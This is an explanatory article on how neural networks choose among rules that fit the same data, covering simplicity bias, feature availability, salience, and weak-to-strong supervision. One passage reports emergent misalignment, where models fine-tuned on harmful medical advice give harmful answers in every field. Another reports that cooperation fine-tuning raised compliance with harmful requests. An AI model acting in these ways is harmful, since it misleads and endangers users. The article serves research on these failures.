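# Simplicity bias and feature salience: which of several fitting rules a pretrained model learns

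## Several rules can fit the same training data

More than one rule usually fits a set of training examples, and researchers use two ideas to explain which one a neural network learns. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use simple functions or features when more complex ones would fit as well or better. Feature salience applies to pretrained networks, and is how readily a given network starts using a particular property of its input when someone trains or prompts it on a new task. Both ideas matter most when people want a model to handle cases they cannot check themselves, because a model that learned the wrong rule can make mistakes there without anyone noticing.

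### Terms

In a classification task, each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, with a label, which is the output the network should give, such as "cat" or "spam". Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs match the labels. A feature is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label, such as an object's shape or a claim's truth. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. The intended concept is the property that the people who supply the labels want the model to learn. A shortcut is some other feature that predicts the label in training but does not predict it reliably on other inputs.

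Large language models are trained in stages. Pretraining is general training on a large body of data, mostly by predicting the next fragment of text. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a specific task, usually with far fewer examples. In prompting, the user puts instructions or a few solved examples into the text the model reads, without changing its parameters.

For each input, every layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes in. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If a probe can separate true from false among statements it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about truth that a weighted sum can recover. The probe's success doesn't show whether the model's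 outputs depend on that information.

### A worked example

Suppose a supervisor wants a model that accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. She labels 100 answers that she can check, 50 correct and 50 wrong. All the correct answers happen to sound confident, and all the wrong ones sound hesitant. The rules "accept if correct" and "accept if confident" both match all 100 labels.

The model then receives 1,000 harder answers that she cannot check. Half are correct, and sounding confident is now independent of being correct, so half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones sound confident.

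| Kind of answer | Among the 100 | Among the 1,000 | Rule "correct" | Rule "confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct, confident | 50 | 250 | accepts | accepts |
| correct, hesitant | 0 | 250 | accepts | rejects |
| wrong, confident | 0 | 250 | rejects | accepts |
| wrong, hesitant | 50 | 250 | rejects | rejects |

The "correct" rule gets all 1,000 answers right. The "confident" rule is right only in the first and last rows, 500 answers in total, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

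Two other rules also fit her labels, "accept if correct and confident" and "accept if correct or confident", and each would score 75% on the harder set. Her labels determine the output for only two of the four kinds of answer. Each of the other two kinds could be accepted or rejected, so four rules fit in total. This number grows very fast with the number of features. If *k* two-valued features all move together in training, there are 2^*k* kinds of input and the labels determine the output for two of them, so 2^(2^*k* − 2) rules fit. That is 64 rules for three features and more than a billion for five.

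Marking another 10,000 answers of the same sort would not help, because the two middle rows would stay empty. The usual safeguard of testing on held-out labelled examples would not help either, since those examples have the same gap. Adding a few hesitant correct answers would help a good deal, though less than one might hope. If two of the 100 answers were hesitant but correct, the "confident" rule would still match 98 labels, and a network that relies on it would have little error left to correct.

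*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well, on average, on inputs from the training distribution. This causes harm when those predictors behave differently on inputs from other distributions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) quantifies underspecification as the number of ways the standard procedure can fit the data that lead to different predictions outside the training distribution.

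### Networks in the supervisor's position

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in training was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. People go by shape, but the network went by location. This worked on new pictures with the same layout, but the network guessed at random once the researchers varied the positions. The result depended on the kind of network as well as on the pictures. This network was fully connected, so each position in the image had its own weights. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere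 in the image, could not have used that shortcut.

Such coincidences can occur without anyone planting them. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia from X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture. Because pneumonia is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others, this was enough to predict it fairly well. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not remove such coincidences, and that every learning system therefore relies on assumptions beyond its data. Researchers call these assumptions together the system's inductive bias.

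The same ambiguity arises when a language model learns from a prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) prompted two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with sixteen labelled examples that fitted two rules at once. In one case the examples with label 1 were positive film reviews and those with label 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. The researchers then tested the models only on inputs where the two rules disagree, such as praise for a restaurant. A model with no preference would follow each rule on about half of these inputs, so following one rule on well over half shows a preference for it.

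Both versions generally used sentiment. On harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the version without instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) tended to use surface features like word overlap between the two sentences, while the instruction-tuned version used the relation that the dataset was about. Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less favoured rule by naming it in an instruction. Averaged over tasks, the instruction-tuned version's agreement with that rule rose from 30.5% to only 54.7%. These models are long out of date, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The test is still useful, because only inputs on which two rules disagree can show which one a model uses.

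### Simplicity, availability and salience

Writers on this subject often run three things together when they explain why a network took one rule over another.

Simplicity is a property of the whole rule, the function from inputs to labels. One of the oldest of several formal measures is the length of the rule's shortest description, and the principle of minimum description length recommends the shortest account that fits the data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) shows how this can favour a shortcut. Suppose the task is to decide whether two points of a network diagram lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. If every connected pair in training happens to be an opposite pair, then "is there a path between them?" agrees with every label and is shorter to state than the intended rule. Even an intended rule that looks tidy to a person is not always the shortest.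 If the training set for the pattern "some zeros, then equally many ones" has only two positive strings, listing them may be shorter than stating the pattern. In the supervisor's case, "reject anything that contains *perhaps* or *I think*" is far shorter than any procedure for checking answers.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature's availability as how easily a network can extract it from the input, and distinguishes this from predictivity. A feature's availability can change while the rule that uses it stays equally simple. Suppose a picture contains a coloured circle and a coloured square, and the colour of either one gives away the label. "Go by the circle" and "go by the square" are rules of the same form, but enlarging the circle makes its colour more available because it fills more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues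 found that a network can rely on a less predictive feature if that feature is sufficiently more available.

Salience depends on both the feature and the particular pretrained model. The clearest reason to treat it separately from a rule's simplicity or a feature's availability in the input comes from *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026), which pretrained 278 copies of a small model on the same data. The copies differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and all ended pretraining with nearly the same error. After identical fine-tuning, their best accuracy on a new kind of test input ranged from 7% to 50%. Simplicity and availability can't explain this spread, because the inputs and candidate rules were the same for every copy, so it must come from differences inside the copies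 after pretraining.

The three influence each other. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on images with two equally predictive features typically came to represent whichever one a linear probe could decode better before training. Features that are available from the start are thus more likely to become salient. Pretraining can also make features salient that were hard to extract at the start. An untrained network has no easy way to extract the correctness of an answer from a string of words, but a model trained on a large share of what people have written might represent it well. Much of the hope for training with limited supervision depends on this possibility.

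Researchers have measured salience in four main ways:

- linear readability, the accuracy with which a linear probe recovers the feature from the model's frozen activations;
- extractability, which counts the effort needed to decode the feature as well as the accuracy;
- what a prompt elicits, meaning the rule a model follows after a few examples or an instruction;
- how little the model must change, in its parameters or its activations, before it uses the feature.

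Rules that fit the same training data can disagree on other inputs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that a probe's accuracy can be similar on real linguistic labels and random ones, or on a pretrained model and one with random parameters. They propose counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A feature that takes more data or a larger probe to recover then requires more bits. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, use this count to measure extractability. In their example, a probe may detect with high accuracy both that the word "dog" occurs in a sentence and that "dog" is the subject of "run", though the first is easier to detect.

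Even if a probe can easily read a feature, the model may not use it after fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) therefore treats learning to represent a feature and learning to prefer it as separate steps. Similarly, Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found that some facts a model recalls reliably do not help it learn related new ones, and that linear readability was a better predictor than recall of which facts would help.

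Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers from one narrow field, such as bad medical advice, illustrates the fourth measure. At least two rules fit the data: give harmful answers in that field, or give them everywhere. Models often learn the second. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this, and that models can learn the narrow rule but the general one is more stable and more efficient. The related post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* explains that the general rule is more efficient because it reaches a lower training error for a given size of change to the model, and more stable because its performance holds up better when researchers disturb that change. The model kept the narrow rule only under an added penalty, and went back to the general one when training continued without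 it.

### When people can judge only some of the inputs

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), describes a much harder problem than the supervisor's. A hypothetical model writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person can reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. People can still label easier cases, but some of their labels are wrong and others are missing.

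Weak labels are imperfect labels from a supervisor (the "weak supervisor") who is less capable than the model being trained (the "strong student"). Errors in these labels add another rule that the student could learn. Suppose the supervisor misjudges five of the 100 answers she labels. "Accept if correct" then matches 95 labels, while "accept whatever she would accept" matches all 100. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits weak labels should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, including the mistakes. Whether it does so with a limited number of labels depends partly on how easy the mistakes are to learn.

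The two empty rows are a problem of missing labels. Coverage expansion is a student's correct extension of labels to inputs that its supervisor could not label reliably. For the 1,000 harder answers, it would mean accepting the hesitant correct ones and rejecting the confident wrong ones. The 100 labels alone cannot produce that result, because they fit a student that fails to do this equally well. When labels exist only for inputs that people can judge, how the model treats the rest may depend on the network's design, the training procedure or whatever pretraining has made salient. Burns and colleagues conjecture that a strong model often already represents the intended concept, so that labels need only draw it out, but they list a good definition of "salience" among their open questions.

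It is still hard to predict how a model will generalize. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised one behavioural trait at a time, such as cooperation or power-seeking, in three language models and recorded what happened to 23 others. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The best forecasts of such side effects came from the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35. The team ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and behavioural traits are less precisely defined than a rule for sorting answers. Their best method also requires someone to score how the other models turned out, which is impossible on inputs that people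 cannot judge.

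## Small networks that use only the simplest feature

Testing whether simplicity decides which feature a network learns requires knowing how simple each feature is, and nobody knows this exactly for photographs or text. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, therefore built data in which they set the simplicity and predictivity of every feature. The networks they trained on it used the simplest feature and almost nothing else, even when other features would have given better accuracy.

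### Features of known simplicity

Each example in the synthetic data is a list of numbers, 50 by default, with a positive or negative label, and each number is one feature. In a linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a slab feature, the two classes occupy alternating stretches of the number line. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece. A five-slab feature changes class four times along the line, and a classifier needs a zigzag of four pieces to follow it. A seven-slab feature needs six.

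One dataset combined a linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and another combined a five-slab feature with 49 seven-slab features. Each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. The team also made images by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck.

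### Randomising one feature at a time

Ordinary test accuracy can't show which of these features a network uses, so after training, Shah and colleagues replaced only one feature's value in each test example with the value from another random example. This breaks the link between that feature and the label. Accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance for two equally common classes, if the network depends only on that feature, and doesn't change if the network doesn't use it.

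The table gives a score for how well the networks' outputs separate the two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Training data | Test data unaltered | Simplest feature randomised | All other features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, 49 five-slab features | 1.00 | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab feature, 49 seven-slab features | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit above photograph | 1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

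The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the synthetic data, and for four well-known image networks on the pictures. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the regularisation made no difference, and neither did raising the number of complex features to 249 against a single linear one. The networks could learn the complex features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, they reached 100% accuracy on the slabs with the same number of examples, and one of the image networks reached 95.4% accuracy on cars and trucks alone. The digit may also have been more available to the networks than the photograph, so the picture experiment doesn't separate the effect of simplicity from that of availability.

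The researchers also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, and the proof suggests a cause. In its simplified data, the linear feature is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The slab feature is 0 for negative examples and, with equal probability, +1 or −1 for positive ones. Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A larger weight on the linear feature helps with every example, so every step moves that weight the same way. Changing the weight on the slab feature helps with about half of the positive examples and hurts with the other half, so the effects nearly cancel. By the time the linear weight is large enough to classify almost everything, the slab weight has barely moved from its small random starting value, and little error remains to move it further.

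### When the simple feature is sometimes wrong

If every feature is perfectly predictive, a network loses no accuracy on similar data by using just one. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature unreliable. In 10% of examples, its value was close to zero and unrelated to the label, so a rule based on that feature alone could get only half of those examples right, for 95% accuracy overall. The other 49 features had seven slabs each, and any one of them was enough to predict the label perfectly.

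Six fully connected networks of different sizes reached test accuracies of 94.0–94.9%. Randomising the linear feature lowered these to 49.7–49.8%. The team had tried 180 combinations of training settings for each size and kept the best, though they note that this doesn't prove that ordinary training can never do better. Accuracy on the training data was 98.4–99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the exceptions in the training set, but in a way that didn't carry over to new examples. Fully connected networks of the same sizes had reached about 100% on new examples when trained on the slabs alone.

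Combining several networks did not improve accuracy on a noisier version of the data, where the linear feature allowed only 75% accuracy. Combining networks often helps because their separate mistakes tend to average out, but these networks had all learned the same linear feature and so misclassified the same examples. Combinations of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. Combining did help on data in which all the features had five slabs, because different networks happened to pick different features. Five networks together did about 15 points better than one, and ten about 20 points better.

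Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to make it fail, didn't remove the bias either. On the digit-and-photograph pictures, it raised accuracy on altered inputs from about zero to at least 98%, but the researchers report that the networks still didn't use the photograph. (Their table contradicts this, with accuracies near 50% in the column for randomised photographs, but that column is probably mislabelled.) On synthetic data with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab features, the networks became more robust by combining several of the five-slab features. Full robustness would have required the seven-slab features too, and when the researchers trained for that much robustness, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

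### How far the claims reach

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues suggested that simplicity bias could explain why networks in general are fragile. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but its published reviews include objections. One reviewer wrote that "we can always construct a dataset where a simplicity-biased algorithm will fail". Another lowered their score because the researchers had not dealt adequately with the overclaiming.

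The NeurIPS meta-review accepted the paper but required narrower claims, because the experiments gave no evidence that the bias harms networks trained on natural images. It also noted that the proof assumes more than *e*^6400 input features, even at an unrealistically large learning rate, and raised the question of whether the effect needs many complex features alongside one simple one. The published paper's appendix addresses this question with an experiment on only two features, one linear and one with seven slabs, in which the networks still used only the linear one.

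A reviewer also doubted that an MNIST digit is necessarily simpler than a CIFAR photograph. In their reply, which NeurIPS also published, the researchers said that a linear model reaches 99.9% accuracy on the digits and only 68.9% on the photographs. They agreed to state that their results apply to their own datasets.

The reviewers were right that the experiments are limited in scope. They show that standard training can produce this behaviour even when the network is large enough and has enough data to avoid it. They don't show how often real data contain one simple feature that predicts the label well and many complex ones that predict it better.

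### Networks trained on pretrained features

Real data come without a list of features, so there is nothing obvious to randomise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, use directions instead, which are weighted sums of the input numbers. They define a network as showing simplicity bias if its output depends on only a few directions even though the rest of the input would be enough to train another accurate network. The second condition is needed because a network can sort inputs into two easily separated classes using only one direction, so depending on few directions doesn't by itself indicate a bias.

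Morwani and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer meets this definition on a broad family of datasets, provided training converges. In these datasets, the features are independent of each other within each class, and exactly one feature separates the classes with a single threshold, by a wide enough margin. The trained network depends on that feature alone, no matter how many others could separate the classes with a more complicated boundary.

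Their experiments come closer to how people use large models. They took an image network pretrained on the large ImageNet collection, froze it, and trained a small network on the 2,048 numbers it produces for each picture. On a dataset of water birds and land birds, the small network was right 91.9% of the time. Accuracy was still 91.5% when the researchers kept only three directions in the space of those numbers and replaced everything else with values from other pictures. On a dataset with ten object classes, keeping ten directions and replacing the rest lowered accuracy only from 79.5% to 75.9%. Replacing those ten directions and keeping the rest lowered it to 9.3%, about chance. New networks trained without the directions the first ones relied on still did well on these datasets.

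This result shows that a small network trained on rich pretrained features can leave much of their useful information unused. It doesn't show that the network learned a shortcut, because the directions aren't labeled and the three that the bird classifier used may carry information about the bird, the background or both.

Morwani and colleagues also made combining networks more useful by training the second network on inputs from which they had removed the directions the first one used. On a two-class dataset, when they trained two networks independently, about 96% of the mistakes made by the more accurate network were also made by the other. With their method, the overlap fell to about 79%. Averaging this second pair also gave more accurate answers than averaging the independent pair when the researchers added noise to the features.

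### When the simple feature leaves the label open

Networks do use complex features in some datasets. *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees* (Du, 2023) also joined digits to photographs, but paired each digit with two kinds of photograph. A one came with a car or a cat, and a two with a dog or a truck. The label was the object in the photograph, so the digit narrowed the four classes down to two. At test time, every digit appeared with every kind of photograph.

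The network still used the digit first. It labeled 99.7% of the test images with a one "car" or "cat", whatever the photograph showed. It then used the photograph to select between those two labels, so when a one appeared with a dog, it labeled the image "cat" 99% of the time. Overall accuracy was 49.2%, close to the 50% that this two-step rule allows, since half of the test images had a digit that ruled out the right label. But the network gave animals an animal label and vehicles a vehicle label 96.8% of the time. In a version with three levels, the networks used the position of a white patch first, then the digit, then the photograph.

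Because the network had some information about the photographs, Du tried to recover more of it by retraining only the final layer on images in which digit and photograph were independent. Accuracy rose to 68.1%, well below the 87.8% for a network trained on photographs alone, so some of the missing information was probably lost in earlier layers.

Du argues that these findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because the digit determined the label completely in Shah's images but only partly in Du's. The noisy linear feature is harder to reconcile with this explanation, since it also left some labels undecided, yet the networks still did not use the slabs. Comparing the two cases requires a measure of how much a simple feature leaves unexplained.

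### Counting bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose such a measure. They treat learning as an attempt to transmit the training labels in as few bits as possible to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects whatever the rule gets wrong. The total cost for *N* examples is

*total bits* = *L* + *N* × *h*

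where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and *h* is the average number of bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained. A label to which the rule gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. The theory predicts that a network will learn whichever rule has the lowest total. The cost of describing the rule dominates when there are few examples, which favours simple rules. As examples accumulate, the cost of the unexplained labels grows in proportion, and a more accurate rule eventually becomes cheaper overall.

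Suppose a simple rule is right 90% of the time. If it gives its own answer a probability of 0.9, each correct prediction costs 0.152 bits and each error costs 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.469 bits per label. Suppose also that an exact rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe and leaves nothing unexplained. With 1,000 examples, the simple rule's errors cost 469 bits, so it is the cheaper choice. With 5,000 they cost 2,345 bits and the exact rule wins. The two are equal at 1,000 / 0.469, or about 2,130 examples. The same calculation for other levels of reliability gives:

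| Simple rule is right | Bits left per label | Examples before the exact rule wins | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | about 1,230 | about 310 |
| 90% | 0.469 | about 2,130 | about 210 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 12,400 | about 120 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 87,700 | about 90 |
| 100% | 0 | never | none |

The amount of data needed rises steeply as the simple rule becomes more reliable, but the number of exceptions needed falls because each error is penalized more heavily when the rule is rarely wrong. A few hundred deliberately chosen exceptions could therefore replace tens of thousands of ordinary examples.

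In Du's data, the digit left two equally likely labels, so encoding the correct one takes one extra bit per example, or 20,000 bits over 20,000 training images. In the noisy slab data, only a tenth of the labels were in doubt, so encoding them takes 4,000 extra bits over 40,000 examples. Networks that use the photographs but not the slabs would be consistent with the theory if a slab rule takes at least 4,000 more bits to describe than a linear one. Shah and colleagues didn't measure that difference. The theory also implies that their networks would eventually switch to the slabs with more data, whereas the proof about weights that barely move suggests that training could miss a better rule even when its total description is shorter.

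### Testing the prediction

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues needed each rule's description length in bits, which they measured by how quickly a network learns the rule. They trained networks on more and more examples in which only one feature was informative, and had each network predict the next block of labels. They counted the extra bits the networks needed before their predictions settled as the rule's description length. By this measure, a simple rule is one that a network can learn from few examples.

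The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one set-up, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour did so 75% of the time. The theory predicted that networks would use colour when they had few examples and shape when they had more. In another set-up, shape was right only 85% of the time. Each image also carried a small pattern that showed which of two groups it came from, and the pattern and colour together gave the label exactly. A network had to memorise 100 patterns to use this rule. In this case, the theory predicted that networks would use shape at moderate sample sizes and stop using it at large ones.

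Both switches happened at about the predicted sample sizes. When the team varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the points at which the trained networks' reliance on the two features crossed over. This is strong evidence that learning speed on each feature alone predicts which one a network chooses, but the claim is narrow because the predictions relied on training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The networks had only two hidden layers and the images were tiny. The theory also considers only rules that use one type of feature each and predicts abrupt switches, whereas the real networks moved gradually from one feature to the other.

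### When more data helps

If the theory holds, more data corrects a shortcut only when the data include exceptions to it. The supervisor's 100 answers included none, so if confidence is a simpler rule than correctness, the model would favor confidence however many such answers it saw. Likewise, adding millions more pictures to the 50,000 training pictures that join digits to cars and trucks would not push a network to use the photographs if the new pictures were of the same kind.

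More data can also make a model rely less on the intended feature. In the set-up with the memorised patterns, Marty and colleagues found that this reliance peaked at moderate sample sizes and then fell. They conclude that limiting the data can protect a model from complex rules that happen to fit better. With weak labels, more data can similarly favour imitating the supervisor. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the rule "accept if correct" leaves about 0.286 bits per label unexplained, while imitating the supervisor leaves none. If the imitation rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 3,490 examples.

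All these figures depend on what the network has already learned, since prior knowledge shortens the description of some rules. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of the intended rule, though they didn't test this. If pretraining cut the difference in description length in the worked example from 1,000 bits to 100, the network would learn the exact rule after about 213 examples. If it made the intended rule's description shorter than the shortcut's, the network would learn the intended rule even with no exceptions in the data.

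An appendix experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to testing this on a small scale. They trained a network on seven-slab features alone, so that it used a complex feature, and mixed its weights with random ones in varying proportions. They then trained each mixture on data that also contained a linear feature. When at least half of the mixture was random, the network ended up using only the linear feature. When most of it came from the slab network, it still relied partly on the slabs. Even the unmixed slab network began using the linear feature, although it could already classify the data perfectly without it. The researchers suggest that its training error may not have been exactly zero at the start, in which case training could still reduce it.

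## When an easy feature beats a more reliable one

The networks trained on slab data favoured a feature that needed a simpler rule than its rivals. In most of Hermann and colleagues' experiments, two features need the same simple rule and differ only in predictivity and availability, which the researchers can set separately.

### Setting reliability and ease separately

Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: z_s for the shortcut and z_c for what Hermann and colleagues call the core feature, the more predictive of the two. In positive examples, each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of μ. In negative examples, the mean is −μ. The best way to use either number alone is to answer "positive" when it is above zero. The share of examples that this rule gets right is the feature's predictivity, ρ:

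ρ = Φ(μ)

Here Φ(μ) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution falls below μ. A mean of 1.04 gives a predictivity of 0.85, and a mean of 1.28 gives 0.90. Within each class the two numbers are correlated (0.6 in the main experiments), so when one feature points to the wrong class, the other often does too.

The network doesn't receive these two numbers. It receives a list *x* of 100 numbers:

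*x* = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Each *w* is a random direction in input space, and each α is an amplification factor. A larger α represents a feature that repeats many times in the input or varies over a wider range. The other way to change availability is nesting, which passes one of the two parts through a random multilayer network before they are added together. The feature remains recoverable, but the trained network has to undo more processing before using it. Neither amplification nor nesting changes ρ.

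### How much the shortcut should count

Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90. The most accurate classifier adds up the two numbers with weights that depend on the means and on the correlation *r*:

shortcut weight = (μ_s − *r*μ_c) / (1 − *r*²) = (1.036 − 0.6 × 1.282) / 0.64 ≈ 0.42

core weight = (μ_c − *r*μ_s) / (1 − *r*²) = (1.282 − 0.6 × 1.036) / 0.64 ≈ 1.03

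The core feature should count about 2.5 times as much as the shortcut, even though it is only five points more reliable. The two features share much of their noise, so the shortcut adds little information beyond the core feature. If the shortcut's predictivity were about 0.78, its best weight would be zero.

A classifier that gets the weights wrong loses almost no accuracy on data like its training data. The table gives the accuracy of four rules on such data and on new data where the shortcut has become pure noise.

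| Rule | Same kind of data | Shortcut turned to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Best weights (0.42 and 1.03) | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Equal weights | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| Shortcut alone | 85.0% | 50.0% |

Equal weights cost half a point on ordinary test data and more than six points once the shortcut stops working. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure directly which feature a classifier uses. They run it on *n* = 900 pairs of values spread evenly over a grid and compute

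reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

where ŷ is 1 if the classifier answers "positive" and 0 if it answers "negative". Reliance is +1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Some use of the shortcut is legitimate, so they subtract the amount that the best classifier would make:

shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier

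In the worked case, the optimal classifier has a reliance of about −0.7. Equal weights give about −0.2, so the shortcut bias is about 0.5.

### What trained networks do

Hermann and colleagues trained eight-layer fully connected networks on 3,200 examples. They kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.90 and varied the shortcut's predictivity and amplification. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they also favoured a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. One network shown in detail had a shortcut bias of 0.53, which on data like those in the worked case would mean giving the shortcut slightly more weight than the core feature. The pattern also held with the correlation changed to 0.4 or 0.8.

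Amplifying the shortcut doesn't change which rule is best, because a classifier can cancel the amplification with a smaller weight. But at an amplification ratio of 64, this requires about 158 times as much weight on the core feature's direction as on the shortcut's (64 × 2.47). Training has to create that difference from random weights of similar size.

The bias also depended on the network's design. With a ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, it grew as the researchers added layers. Networks with linear units, which can compute only a weighted sum however many layers they have, showed relatively little bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias, whether they were ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, or tanh units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When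 both features had the same amplification, the networks favoured the one under fewer random layers.

These experiments set how available each feature is, but availability has no agreed general measure. According to Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, researchers have variously equated an easy feature with a short description, a low frequency, a small model that can learn it, or good linear decoding before training. Paren measures it by the length of a string of bits. The label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd number of ones, so the feature is harder to find in longer strings. On these data, Transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) handled noisy labels better than fully connected networks but struggled with long strings, where fully connected networks improved steadily with more data. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters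 and different training settings, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a feature's availability depends partly on the kind of network that has to extract it.

### Size on the page

Hermann and colleagues tested amplification in pictures with the coloured circles and squares described earlier, where the two hidden numbers set the colours and the circle was the shortcut. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, from random starting weights, and enlarged the circle from 400 pixels to as many as 2,000, which is only 4% of the image. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network favoured it even if its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why image networks often rely on backgrounds and textures, which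 cover large areas, instead of an object's shape.

The team then tested photographs. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, they made the bird's type match the label in 99% of the training images and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 did much better on test images where bird and background agreed and much worse where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities, where the label was whether the face was "attractive" and the other feature was whether it was smiling.

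Hermann and colleagues infer from this gap that the background is more available than the bird. That inference is weak on its own, because it defines availability by the behaviour that availability is meant to explain. The optimal classifier also has an advantage, since it reflects how well each feature predicts the label but not how hard it is to recognise a bird after 1,200 training pictures. Changing the pictures gives better evidence. The network classified more of the conflicting images by the bird when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise to it. Enlarging the bird both makes it easier to see and hides more of the scene, but removing patches of background leaves the bird unchanged.

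### Why nonlinear networks have the bias

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks with the neural tangent kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *x*′) that describes how much a training step on input *x*′ changes a network's output for input *x*. In a very wide network, the kernel barely changes during training, so researchers can calculate the trained network's output from the initial kernel.

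They do this by splitting the output into eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs φ that keeps its shape when one averages it over the data using the kernel, and only grows or shrinks by a factor λ, its eigenvalue:

∫ *k*(*x*, *x*′) φ(*x*′) *p*(*x*′) d*x*′ = λ φ(*x*)

Here *p* is the data distribution. The trained output is a sum of the eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues, and the argument depends on how many of these there are.

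In the analysis, each class is a tight cluster. The centre *c* of the positive class has coordinates α_sμ_s and α_cμ_c, and the negative class is centred at −*c*. For a linear network, the kernel is the dot product of two inputs, and only one eigenfunction has a non-zero eigenvalue. That eigenfunction measures how far an input lies in the direction of *c*.

For a ReLU network, the kernel also depends on the angle between the two inputs in a nonlinear way. This adds a second eigenfunction:

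φ(*x*) = (‖*x*‖ / ‖*c*‖) × (1 + cos² θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between *x* and *c*, and ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*. Its value is the same for *x* and −*x*, so it can't separate the classes alone, but it forms part of the output.

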